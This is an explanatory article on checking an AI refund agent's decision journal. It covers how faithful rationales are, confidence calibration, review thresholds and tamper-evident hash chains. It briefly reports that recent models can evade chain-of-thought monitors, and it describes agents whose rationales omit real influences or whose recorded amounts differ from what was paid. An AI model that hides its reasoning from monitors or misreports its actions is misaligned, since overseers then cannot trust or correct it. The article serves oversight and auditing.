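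The experiment whose records most resemble a decision journal is *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which six language models played poker against each other and against simple programs. Before each move, a model had to write a short reason and fill in a structured record. Another language model then checked 2,427 of these decisions against facts such as the odds of winning. It classed 31% of explanations as rationalised in the opening round, when players see only their own cards, and 61–65% in later rounds. The figure was 77% for high-risk moves. A rule-based checker flagged fewer explanations, 15% in the opening round and 39% in the last.

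The audit counted contradictions, implausible justifications and missing considerations as "rationalised", and it did not rerun any decisions. A player that reasoned badly but reported its reasoning faithfully could therefore fail. The auditing models also became less reliable as the game grew more complex. Even so, the explanations got worse as the decisions got harder, although the players wrote their reasons before acting, as FINOS recommends. A supervisor who reads rationales mainly for difficult refunds is probably reading the least reliable ones.

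Wang and colleagues also changed a recorded belief and reran the decision. Each player recorded its beliefs about opponents as numerical ratings, such as for aggressiveness, and consulted them before moving. Changing one rating changed the move in about a quarter of cases, mostly in the expected direction. This is evidence that the ratings influenced decisions, and it suggests that operators should trust recorded values that the agent reads back as input more than sentences it only writes.

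Matching patients to clinical trials is closer to refund work, because the model applies written criteria to a file. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested several systems built on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. When a system rejected a patient, one model edited the patient's record to remove the stated reasons, a second model checked the edit, and the system decided again. The best system reversed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. Telling one system to list everything that would have to change for it to reverse its decision raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

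Some of these failures come from invalid edits, since a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid. In others, the decision may also have depended on factors the system didn't list. Either way, a customer who fixes the problem named in her refusal letter and is refused again will conclude that the first letter was wrong.

Tests of whether a stated reason affected a decision are easy to get wrong. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models quiz questions with several candidate answers, each with a short profile. The models had to name a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length. With three models and four candidates, cases where the model switched to the rejected candidate only when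 given the missing fact were about 3.6 times as common as cases where it switched only when given the irrelevant sentence. The result did not replicate in three other models or in a version with six candidates.

In the six-candidate version, an irrelevant sentence affected the model's choice more when Rastogi put it in the profile the model had criticised than when he put the same sentence in one it had never mentioned. An edit can apparently matter because of its location, whatever its content, so the operator's control edit belongs in the order record, next to the purchase date. In 17.1% of the responses Rastogi could check, his program for reading answers had picked the option the model had just rejected. An operator can avoid that error by counting refund calls instead of interpreting the agent's prose.

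Using a larger model helps to some extent. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name edits to an input that would change their own decisions, and found that larger models more often named edits that did. A prompt that guided the model with a rationale produced edits that were smaller and closer to those a human would choose, but that changed the decision less often. An operator who rewrites the instructions to get clearer rationales may therefore get rationales that are no more faithful.

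The newest models can also hide things from a reader of their reasoning. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than the company's GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

### Is an unreliable reason worth recording?

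In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues that people give language models too much credit for explaining decisions. The paper covers models that explain human choices, but its standard also suits an agent that explains its own. A model can predict a choice correctly, or generate a convincing rationale for it, without explaining the decision. To claim that the model has explained it, somebody needs evidence that ties the rationale to whatever produced the choice and rules out the possibility that the rationale is only a plausible story.

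The seller could apply this standard by giving another model the facts of a refund and the decision, but nothing from the agent's run, and asking it to write a reason. If reviewers find the invented reason as convincing as the agent's own, their approval is not evidence that the agent's reason is faithful. Wenshuo Wang also wants each claim to specify exactly what it explains and to stay within the cases tested. "This agent version responds to the purchase date on first purchases" meets that requirement better than "the agent follows the refund policy".

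*From Plausible to Actionable* also questions whether models' explanations of themselves are faithful, but argues that existing tests are not suited to such explanations. If so, a flip rate of 65% does not show that 65% of reasons are faithful. The operator's repeated runs and control edits answer part of this objection, but they measure the agent's behaviour and do not directly show its internal process.

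Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent's recorded reasons can mislead. An agent may fill the required fields with plausible but empty text. Model families also explain themselves differently, so a firm's recorded rationales may change when it switches models even if its refunds don't. They argue that flawed reasons are still more useful than none, and that firms must record reasons before they can study whether those reasons reflect how the agent decided. An operator can check whether the agent's actions fit its stated intentions. For example, if the seller's agent gives "fault exception" as its reason but never opened the incident log, the operator has found a problem without a rerun.

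Human self-reports have a similar weakness. Wenshuo Wang cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices after experimenters had secretly manipulated the outcomes. Doctors' notes are still useful, partly because the file also contains test results and prescriptions. A refund rationale needs to be kept with similar records.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) defend stated reasons on different grounds in *Follow the Norm*. In their account, accountability means that an actor explains its conduct to people who can question and judge it. Those people cannot observe the actor's mind, so they judge the explanation they receive. Nguyen and colleagues treat an AI system as a "proxy actor" for this purpose, without claiming that it is morally responsible. They argue that even a reason composed after the fact reveals the system's priorities.

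One study tested three models on dilemmas such as whether to reveal a secret. Training on norm-breaking advice shifted the models' usual justifications from safety towards self-interest, so the stated reasons did reflect a change in the model. But instructions at the start of the conversation could bring out or suppress the same pattern. An operator who edits the prompt and then sees different reasons in the journal therefore can't tell from the reasons alone how fundamental the change is.

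The accountability argument works for judging whether a refusal was justified. If the customer did ask on day 41 and the limit is 30 days, the firm can defend the refusal whatever went on inside the model. The argument works less well for an operator who wants to know how the agent will handle future requests. That depends on what causes the agent's decisions, so Wenshuo Wang's stricter standard is the right one for this purpose.

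### Letting explicit rules decide

A firm can avoid much of the problem by taking the decision away from the language model. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* presents such a system, VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials. Language models read the text, but the decision comes from a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

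In VERDICT, a language model translates the trial's criteria into small conditions, such as a minimum age or the absence of a diagnosis, and looks up each one in the patient's record. It marks a value as observed if the record contains it, as imputed if a written policy supplies a default, and otherwise as unresolved. The solver derives the decision and keeps the derivation. A related solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. Finally, a language model puts all this into plain sentences.

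For the software seller, the refund policy and its exception for faults would become a single formula:

refund ⇔ (first purchase and days ≤ 30) or (renewal and days ≤ 14) or fault

For a first purchase on day 41 with no fault, all three parts of the formula are false, so the answer is no. The recorded derivation is the procedure that produced the refusal, and a reader can rerun it. The formula has no term for a threat of a bad review, so such a threat cannot affect the solver's result. It could still affect the language model that reads the customer's message and decides whether "your product is useless" describes a fault.

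The solver did not make the system less accurate. On 552 patient–trial pairs, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 scored 0.900 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and wrongly accepted patients. The best competing system scored 0.884. On a second set of 363 pairs with GPT-5-mini, the scores were 0.828 and 0.776. Once the conditions are correct, the solver applies a policy for missing data the same way every time. The competing systems reached the decision the policy required in only 71–81% of cases, even when the researchers applied the policy for them condition by condition. One clinician compared 32 pairs of rationales and preferred VERDICT's in 24, with five ties.

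VERDICT with GPT-5-mini still disagreed with the official answer on 59 of the 363 pairs. In ten of these, or 2.8% of all decisions, the language model had mistranslated the text. Another 31 arose because VERDICT and the benchmark handled missing information differently. VERDICT guarantees that changing the listed conditions will reverse the decision, but only for the translated version of the case. If the translation is wrong, the solver will reach the wrong answer even though its reasoning is valid. The patient records were synthetic and short, so real files could produce more errors.

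Missing information would be the seller's biggest risk too. When a condition is unresolved, VERDICT assumes a value that would make the patient eligible, if one exists, and lists the assumption. This is sensible when a clinic will check the assumption at the first visit. In a refund system, the solver would assume a fault and approve the payment whenever the incident log was unavailable. The seller would have to write a different default, such as sending the case to a person.

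Even when rules make a decision, the written explanation of it can mislead. Arunkumar tested this on 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in areas such as access control and public benefits. The rules decided each case, and a model wrote a short explanation for an audit log. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again for owning the home.

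Arunkumar counts an explanation as useful if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. This requires citing at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. Where refusals usually had several reasons, the five strongest models met this requirement in 92–99% of cases and the smallest models in 23–70%. With four or more reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%. Asking the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models with the most room to improve.

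Model reviewers can also miss this failure. When Arunkumar asked three models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they gave high marks to 84–89% of explanations, good and bad alike. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. The seller should therefore have its software list every failed condition in the entry, and should ask reviewers whether a customer who followed the explanation would get her refund. Arunkumar warns that full lists can help someone probing an access system. They can also help a fraudster testing refund rules.

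The approach suits refunds because the refund policy can be written as a formula. It only partly suits decisions about emailing prospects. A solver can enforce an opt-out or a limit of two emails a month, but the model must still judge whether a bakery with six employees would want the product, and the recorded reason for that judgement is still the model's own account.

### What an operator can conclude from a rationale

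An operator can treat a rationale as a set of claims to check. If the entry for a refusal reads "day 41, no fault on record", the operator can check both claims against the order system and the incident log. If both are true, the policy supports the refusal, and support staff can tell the customer that her request came too late. They should not assure her that nothing else influenced the decision, because the results on planted hints show that a rationale can easily leave out an influence.

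The operator also cannot assume that removing the stated reason would change the decision. Suppose the head of support extends the limit from 30 to 45 days because so many refusals cite it. The agent may still refuse some of the same customers on other grounds. Before announcing the change, the firm could rerun last month's refusals under the new limit to see how many customers the agent would still refuse.

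A high stated confidence doesn't make a rationale more faithful, because the confidence figure can also be wrong. Only an independent record can show that a payment was made. Reason codes are still useful for starting an investigation. If the number of decisions coded "fault exception" doubles in a week, the operator should check whether late refunds have also risen or only the agent's wording has changed.

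An operator can measure how far to trust a reason code that matters. It takes fifty refunds recorded as "within 30 days", moves each purchase date past the limit, reruns the agent several times on each case, and counts how many refunds become refusals. If nearly all do, the date has a strong influence on this version of the agent in cases like these. If only half do, the operator should look for what else those customers have in common. The operator needs to repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes.

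## What does the recorded confidence mean, and when should it trigger review?

The agent gave refund D-0312 a confidence of 0.92, and the refund later proved right. One correct decision is weak evidence that 0.92 was a good estimate, because an agent that is right only half the time also gets many refunds right. To check the estimate, the operator has to look at every decision logged at about 0.92. If the figure is accurate, about 92% of them will prove right.

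The agent's instructions also have to define what it is estimating. Given only the question "How confident are you?", the agent may estimate the chance that the payment will go through, which is nearly always high, instead of the chance that the customer was entitled to it. The seller should ask for the probability that the decision will still look right a month later, based on the facts known by then and the policy in force when the agent made it. The outcome field uses the same standard, so the operator can compare the estimate with the outcome.

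### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to record confidence is to have the agent state a number with its decision. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares this method with repeated sampling, token probabilities and separately trained predictors. An operator can also define confidence bands by hand.

| Source | How it would work for a refund | What it needs | Main weakness |
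|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own statement | The agent writes "0.92" next to its decision | One run | Usually too high |
| Repeated sampling | The operator runs the case 20 times, and 18 refunds give 0.90 | 20 times the computing cost | A consistent error looks like certainty |
| Token probabilities | Software reads how likely the model rated each piece of text it wrote | Data that many providers withhold | Depends on wording as well as on the decision |
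| Separate predictor | A small statistical model learns from past entries | Entries with known outcomes | Goes out of date when the agent changes |
| Hand-set band | "High" if the order, payment and incident records agree | A written rule | No probability until someone counts outcomes |

Repeated sampling measures how consistent the agent is. If it always counts the days from the wrong date, it will issue the same wrong refund in all 20 runs and score 1.00. Matsnev tests only stated confidence, arguing that the other methods are too slow or expensive for most firms, or require access that commercial providers don't give.

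Models also tend to round the confidence they state. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was close. Chat models gave rounded figures in 91% of their answers on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did so in 61%. If the seller's agent only writes 0.90 or 0.95, review thresholds of 0.91 and 0.94 send the same decisions to review.

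A single confidence score can also combine doubt about the policy with doubt about what the customer wants. Suppose a customer with two subscriptions writes "please refund my plan". The agent may be sure of the policy but unsure which plan she means. A low score would send the case to a supervisor, who doesn't know either, when the agent should have asked the customer.

Matsnev therefore had agents rate separately how incomplete the request was, and ask a question if the rating reached 0.5. On simulated household tasks, these agents scored on average 73% higher than agents with one confidence figure, on a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions. The method worked less well in a simulated shop, where an agent running on GPT-5.1 recognised only about one in ten incomplete requests. The extra reporting may also have distracted the agents from their work, as average task success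 across all models and tests fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the fullest.

### Measuring whether the confidence is accurate

Suppose an operator checks ten refunds. The agent gave five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those were right. It gave the other five 0.6, and two of those were right.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The operator groups decisions by confidence, takes the gap within each group, and weights it by the group's share of all decisions:

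calibration error = 5/10 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15

The measure ignores direction, so an underconfident agent can score the same as an overconfident one. Michael and colleagues also subtract accuracy from average confidence. Here the agent's average confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.60, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

The Brier score works decision by decision. It takes the stated confidence, subtracts 1 if the decision was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages over all decisions. Lower is better. A right decision at 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the total, but a wrong one adds 0.81:

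Brier score = (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225

Ranking ability is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Researchers call it AUROC, and a value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The six right and four wrong refunds form 24 pairs. The right refund has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong one does in 2, and the two tie in 10, so the result is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

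An agent can do well on calibration without being able to tell its good decisions from its bad ones. If it had given all ten refunds a confidence of 0.6, the scores would be:

| Measure | Confidence of 0.9 or 0.6 | Always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| Ranking ability (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that an agent which always states its average success rate has almost no calibration error. That rate could help the seller decide whether to review all refunds or none, but not which ones to review. The operator therefore needs to check calibration and ranking separately.

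### What researchers have found about agents' confidence

Agents tend to be overconfident, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished work.

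| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | Ranking ability before | Ranking ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimates made beforehand ranked tasks slightly better with all three models, even though the agents had less information. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewing agent. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it might require the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate made after reading a tidy but wrong solution was 82%.

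Early estimates were no more realistic as probabilities, and Gemini's averaged 99%. Asking partway through didn't help much either. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount whether the attempt eventually succeeded or failed.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points but more than doubled the cost per task. With GPT, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad solutions almost equally, so they were no better at ranking good solutions above bad ones. A second opinion from another model may not add much. For 87% of tasks, the three models made the same prediction beforehand about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

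Newer models also overestimate their chances of success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of completing tasks on a computer's command line. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. An operator who switches between such models can't assume that the same recorded confidence implies the same success rate.

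Those tasks are much harder than most refunds, and difficulty affects calibration. Michael and colleagues tested 11 older models on several sets of questions and found that their confidence averaged 88% while their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. A refund agent could also be underconfident about routine requests and overconfident about disputed faults, in which case it would be wrong to apply the same correction to both.

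The tools an agent uses can also affect how confident it is in wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, using questions that the model got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with a search tool. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 87% after training with a tool that runs code.

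Xuan and colleagues explain that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The agent may also treat searching itself as due diligence. If the seller's agent searches the incident reports for a fault, it will usually find one, and an outage that affected other customers may make it more confident in a wrong refund. A program that counts the days since renewal makes such a mistake less likely. But a confidence of 87% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong, so a checking tool doesn't remove the need for calibration.

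Matsnev's June 2026 tests included online shopping and other websites. With GPT-5.1, calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and confidence was too high in every test. Matsnev concludes that the confidence scores can help rank decisions but are not probabilities until someone corrects them against outcomes.

The ranking of successes above failures also needs a check. Agents in these tests stated a confidence at every step, and one method combined these figures by taking their geometric mean. On household tasks, this ranked successes above failures with a score of at least 0.90. When Matsnev replaced the agent's figures with random numbers, the score was still 0.92 to 0.94, because failed runs had more steps and the combined figure fell with length. On simulations of real websites, the agent's own figures scored only 0.46 to 0.66. A journal should therefore record one confidence that the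 agent states for the whole decision, rather than a figure calculated from the steps.

Developers can train agents to give better confidence estimates. In October 2026, Hathidara rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for stating a confidence close to the outcome of a task in a text game. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeded, as its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Ranking in the first few steps improved less, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

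The trained agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although in a second game it improved at this in the early steps. A live test in a simulated shop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded too rarely. For the seller, an agent trained this way might flag disputed faults as risky without identifying which disputed refund it got wrong.

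Training for calibration can also make an agent worse at its job. Xuan and colleagues tested one reward that cut calibration error on factual questions from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. With another reward, accuracy was 46%, but calibration error fell only to 0.30. They tested only short questions with immediate answers, not tasks such as refunds, where the outcome arrives later.

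Leading models also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share on which it guessed, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate". In September 2026, the rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts the late-October rates at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

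A rate of 51% is the share of wrong guesses among only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 51% of the rest, it gives wrong answers to about 20% of all questions. The test covers facts recalled from memory, whereas the seller's agent can look up an order. The figures are most relevant when a look-up fails, because a model that tends to guess may then invent a renewal date and record high confidence in it.

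### Turning 95% into a usable figure

The operator can correct stated confidence without changing the agent. Suppose the seller's journal contains 1,000 refunds logged at 95% confidence. The operator draws 200 of them at random and has someone check each against the order system, the incident log and the policy. Of these, 164 prove right:

164 / 200 = 0.82

The corrected confidence for this group is 82%. If the stated confidence were accurate, about 50 of the 1,000 refunds would be wrong, but the sample suggests about 180. The entry should keep the agent's original 0.95 and record the corrected figure in a separate field, so that the operator can redo the correction later.

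The sample has to be random. Checking only refunds that drew complaints will make the figure too low, and counting every refund without a complaint as right will make it too high, because customers rarely complain about money they should not have received.

The same method works for confidence bands set by hand. An operator can turn "high" into a probability by counting how many decisions in that band were right. Each type of decision needs its own count, since a recorded confidence of 95% may correspond to a different accuracy for refunds than for emails to prospects.

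When the recorded confidence takes many different values, the operator can fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. Platt scaling, a common method, uses an S-shaped curve. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates GPT made after finishing the tasks, and calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the bug-finding instructions.

Correcting the estimates with a rising curve can't change their order, so GPT's ranking ability stayed at a weak 0.58. The corrected estimates would have shown realistically how often GPT succeeds, but would have been little help in choosing which tasks to check.

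### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let p be the corrected probability that the decision is right, L the loss from a wrong decision, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With one, the firm pays c and still loses money on the errors the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The review is cheaper when

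(1 − p) × L × d > c

Solving for p gives the confidence below which the firm should review:

p < 1 − c / (L × d)

Suppose a wrong refund costs the seller $60 on average and a review costs $4. With a perfect reviewer, the confidence threshold for review is 1 − 4/60, or 93.3%. With a reviewer who catches half the errors, it is 1 − 4/30, or 86.7%. A less effective reviewer lowers the threshold because each review prevents less loss.

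The agent's raw 95% is above both thresholds, so the seller would skip the review. The corrected 82% is below both, so the seller should review:

| Confidence used | Loss prevented by a perfect reviewer | Loss prevented by a reviewer who catches half | Review at $4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as stated | $3.00 | $1.50 | No |
| 82%, corrected | $10.80 | $5.40 | Yes |

Reviewing all 1,000 refunds costs $4,000. A perfect reviewer would prevent $10,800 of losses, for a net gain of $6,800, and one who catches half the errors would prevent $5,400, for a net gain of $1,400. An operator who trusts the stated 95% confidence would skip the review and miss that gain.

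The threshold changes with the amount at stake:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with a reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| $60 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| $120 | 96.7% | 93.3% |

If a wrong decision costs less than $4, the rule never triggers a review, however unsure the agent is. A dull email to the wrong prospect may cost less than that. An email to someone who has opted out can cost far more, but the operator can catch it by checking recipients against the opt-out list, without relying on the agent's confidence. Wrongly refusing a refund also needs its own value of L, because the customer may cancel.

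The formula assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If a reviewer who catches half the errors also overturns 2% of correct refunds, and each mistake costs $60, that subtracts about $0.98 (0.82 × 0.02 × $60) from the $5.40 the review prevents. The remaining $4.42 still exceeds the cost of the review, but at a 3% overturn rate the remainder would be less than that cost.

The seller can save money by finding out where the errors are. Suppose that 120 of the 200 checked refunds had the reason code "within the limit", and 114 of these (95%) were right. The other 80 had the code "fault exception", and only 50 (62.5%) were right. If a reviewer catches half the errors, each review prevents an average loss of $1.50 in the first group and $11.25 in the second. Reviewing only the fault exceptions, about 400 of the 1,000 refunds, saves a net $2,900, roughly double the net savings from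 reviewing everything.

The operator should choose such groups before looking at the results. If the operator tries enough reason codes, amounts and customer types, some group will look bad by chance, so any surprising result should be checked on a fresh sample.

The rule also leaves out the benefit of a review to later refunds. If a reviewer discovers that the agent counts days from the wrong date, the operator can fix the instructions and prevent hundreds of later errors. It makes sense to keep checking a small random sample of the refunds that the rule exempts from review, since otherwise the operator would never learn that accuracy had fallen there.

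### How far to trust the 82%

Another random sample of 200 refunds would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard approximation for the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.053

The true accuracy is therefore probably between about 77% and 87%. With a perfect reviewer, the whole range is below the 93.3% threshold, so review is clearly worthwhile. With a reviewer who catches half the errors, the threshold is 86.7%, and the top of the range, 87.3%, is just above it. Review is probably still worthwhile in that case, but the operator can't be certain.

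A smaller sample might not settle even the easier case. If the operator checked 20 refunds and found 16 right, the same formula would give a margin of about 18 percentage points either way, and the range would extend above 93.3%. Checking 800 refunds instead of 200 would halve the margin to about 2.7 points. At $4 per check, the extra 600 would cost $2,400, which is worth paying only if the answer could change what the seller does.

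A customer may complain about a refusal within days, but evidence that a refund went to a fraudster can take weeks to appear. An operator who scores last week's refunds today will therefore miss many of the errors. The seller should score only entries that are at least a month old.

Operators can't always find out whether a decision was right. Suppose the operator can establish the outcome for only 150 of the 200 sampled refunds, and 135 of those were right. That is 90% of the known cases, which would be high enough to skip review by someone who catches half the errors if it held for the whole sample. But the figure for all 200 could be anywhere from 67.5%, if every unknown refund was wrong, to 92.5%, if every one was right. The operator should report this range and try to resolve more of the unknown cases before relaxing the review.

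Reviews can distort the count. If a supervisor corrects a wrong refund before the seller pays it, the firm ends up with the right outcome, but the agent's decision was wrong. The operator has to score the agent's original decision, or every error a supervisor catches will make the agent's confidence look more accurate.

### After a change of model or prompt

The 82% applies to the version of the agent that made those 1,000 refunds. A newer model may make fewer errors but give less accurate confidence estimates. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, a common training stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

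A new prompt can have the same effect even when the model hasn't changed. If the operator tells the agent to look for problems before stating its confidence, the figures may drop by ten points or more while the decisions stay the same. Refunds once logged at 95% will then appear at 85%, and the operator will apply the old correction to the wrong cases unless it is stored with the version numbers in each entry.

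Before switching to the new version of the agent, the operator can run it on the 200 refunds that somebody has already checked, using a test system that moves no money. The new version will decide some of them differently, so a person may have to judge those decisions. The operator then groups the results by the new version's stated confidence and counts how many were right in each group.

Old cases can't cover everything the new version will handle, such as a fault in a feature launched last week. For the first month, the seller could review a larger random share of refunds at every confidence level and recalculate the corrected figure as outcomes arrive. A change in the requests is also a reason to recalibrate. After a long outage, many more customers will ask for the fault exception, and if the agent makes most of its mistakes on those requests, the accuracy of refunds logged at 95% confidence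 will fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

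## How can anyone check that the journal is complete and unaltered?

The estimate that 82% of the seller's high-confidence refunds are right rests on a random sample of journal entries. A refund with no entry could not have been in that sample. The estimate would also mislead if somebody had edited the entries, or if the agent had recorded refunds that differed from the ones it paid. Each of these failures needs its own check:

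| Failure | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry altered later | A manager adds a supervisor's approval after an auditor asks for it | A hash chain, with a copy of its latest code held outside the firm |
| Entry never written | The agent pays a refund while the journal's server is down | Comparison with an independent record |
| Entry false when written | The agent records a refund of $60 but pays $600 | Comparison with an independent record that includes the amount |

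### Protecting entries from later changes

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones. It suits a journal in which outcomes and corrections are added as new records. But an administrator may be able to switch the protection off, and someone who reads the entries later can't tell whether that happened.

A hash chain makes changes visible. Software computes a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code of the one before it. In the system Shaw tested, the formula is

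hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ is its code, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. A toy version lets a reader do the arithmetic by hand. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the refund in dollars, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 10:

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Code (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 | 7 × 10 + 240 = 310 | 19 |
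| 2 | $60 | 7 × 19 + 60 = 193 | 96 |
| 3 | $35 | 7 × 96 + 35 = 707 | 28 |

Suppose someone changes the first refund to $200. Its code should now be 76, which doesn't match the stored 19. If they replace 19 with 76, the second code should be 10, which doesn't match the stored 96. To hide the change, they have to recompute every later code, and the last one changes from 28 to 8. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third code depends on it.

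The toy version is easy to cheat because a refund of $337 gives the same code as one of $240. There is no known practical way to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 code.

Someone with full control of the database can still recompute the whole chain, but digital signatures limit who can do this undetected. The software signs each code with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee who can edit the database but doesn't have the private key can't sign the new codes.

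The seller has the private key, so an auditor also needs a copy of the latest code, stored where the seller can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes a function that returns this code so the operator can store it elsewhere. Without such a copy, an auditor can't detect that someone with full privileges has rewritten the entire chain. If the auditor received the code 28 for the third entry on Monday and that entry has the code 8 on Friday, somebody has rewritten the journal.

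Entries written since the last deposit don't have this protection. At 10,000 entries a month, a daily deposit leaves up to about 330 entries unprotected, and an hourly one about 14.

Nian and colleagues rank these protections on a scale from 0 to 3: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard agent log format that would reach level 2, or level 3 with its optional signatures. The scale has no separate level for a copy held outside the firm, so a journal that its owner could rewrite and sign again still gets the top rating.

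### Why an intact chain can have missing entries

Suppose the agent pays an $80 refund after the second entry, but no entry for it reaches the journal. The software computes the third code from 96, as before. Every code and signature is valid, and the auditor's copy of 28 matches, because the chain can't detect an entry that was never written.

The same applies to false entries. If the agent pays $600 and records $60, the chain preserves the wrong amount perfectly.

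Checking the chain does not reveal the loss of its newest entries, because a chain that ends after the second entry is still valid. An outside copy of the third entry's code would expose the loss, but only if the firm deposited that code before losing the entry.

Shaw showed that a crash can erase records without breaking the chain. A database can be set to confirm that it has saved a record a moment before the record reaches the disk. Shaw crashed a database with this setting in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that the requesting program had already received, seven in total, and every chain still verified. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chain with the program's own list of answers. When the database was set to wait for the disk before confirming, five crashes lost nothing.

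The system normally saves each record before it returns the decision, and returns no decision if the save fails. Shaw ran it 70 times, mostly with faults such as frozen databases, broken network connections and full disks. All 125,112 decisions it returned were in the chain. The tests ran on one laptop and did not include a power failure.

Recording first limits speed, but not enough to matter to the seller, whose agent makes about one decision every four minutes. One chain handled about 58 decisions per second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second.

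A larger drawback is that refunds stop when the journal is unavailable. The product Shaw tested instead lets the action go ahead by default and writes a marker for the gap. The seller might accept that default for a routine look-up but should change it for payments.

Numbering can reveal some missing entries. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating agents after an incident, separate programs watch each channel through which an agent acts and number every event, so a lost event leaves a gap. But a payment made through an unwatched channel gets no number and leaves no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees the integrity of recorded events but lists completeness as a non-goal.

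### How entries come to be false or incomplete

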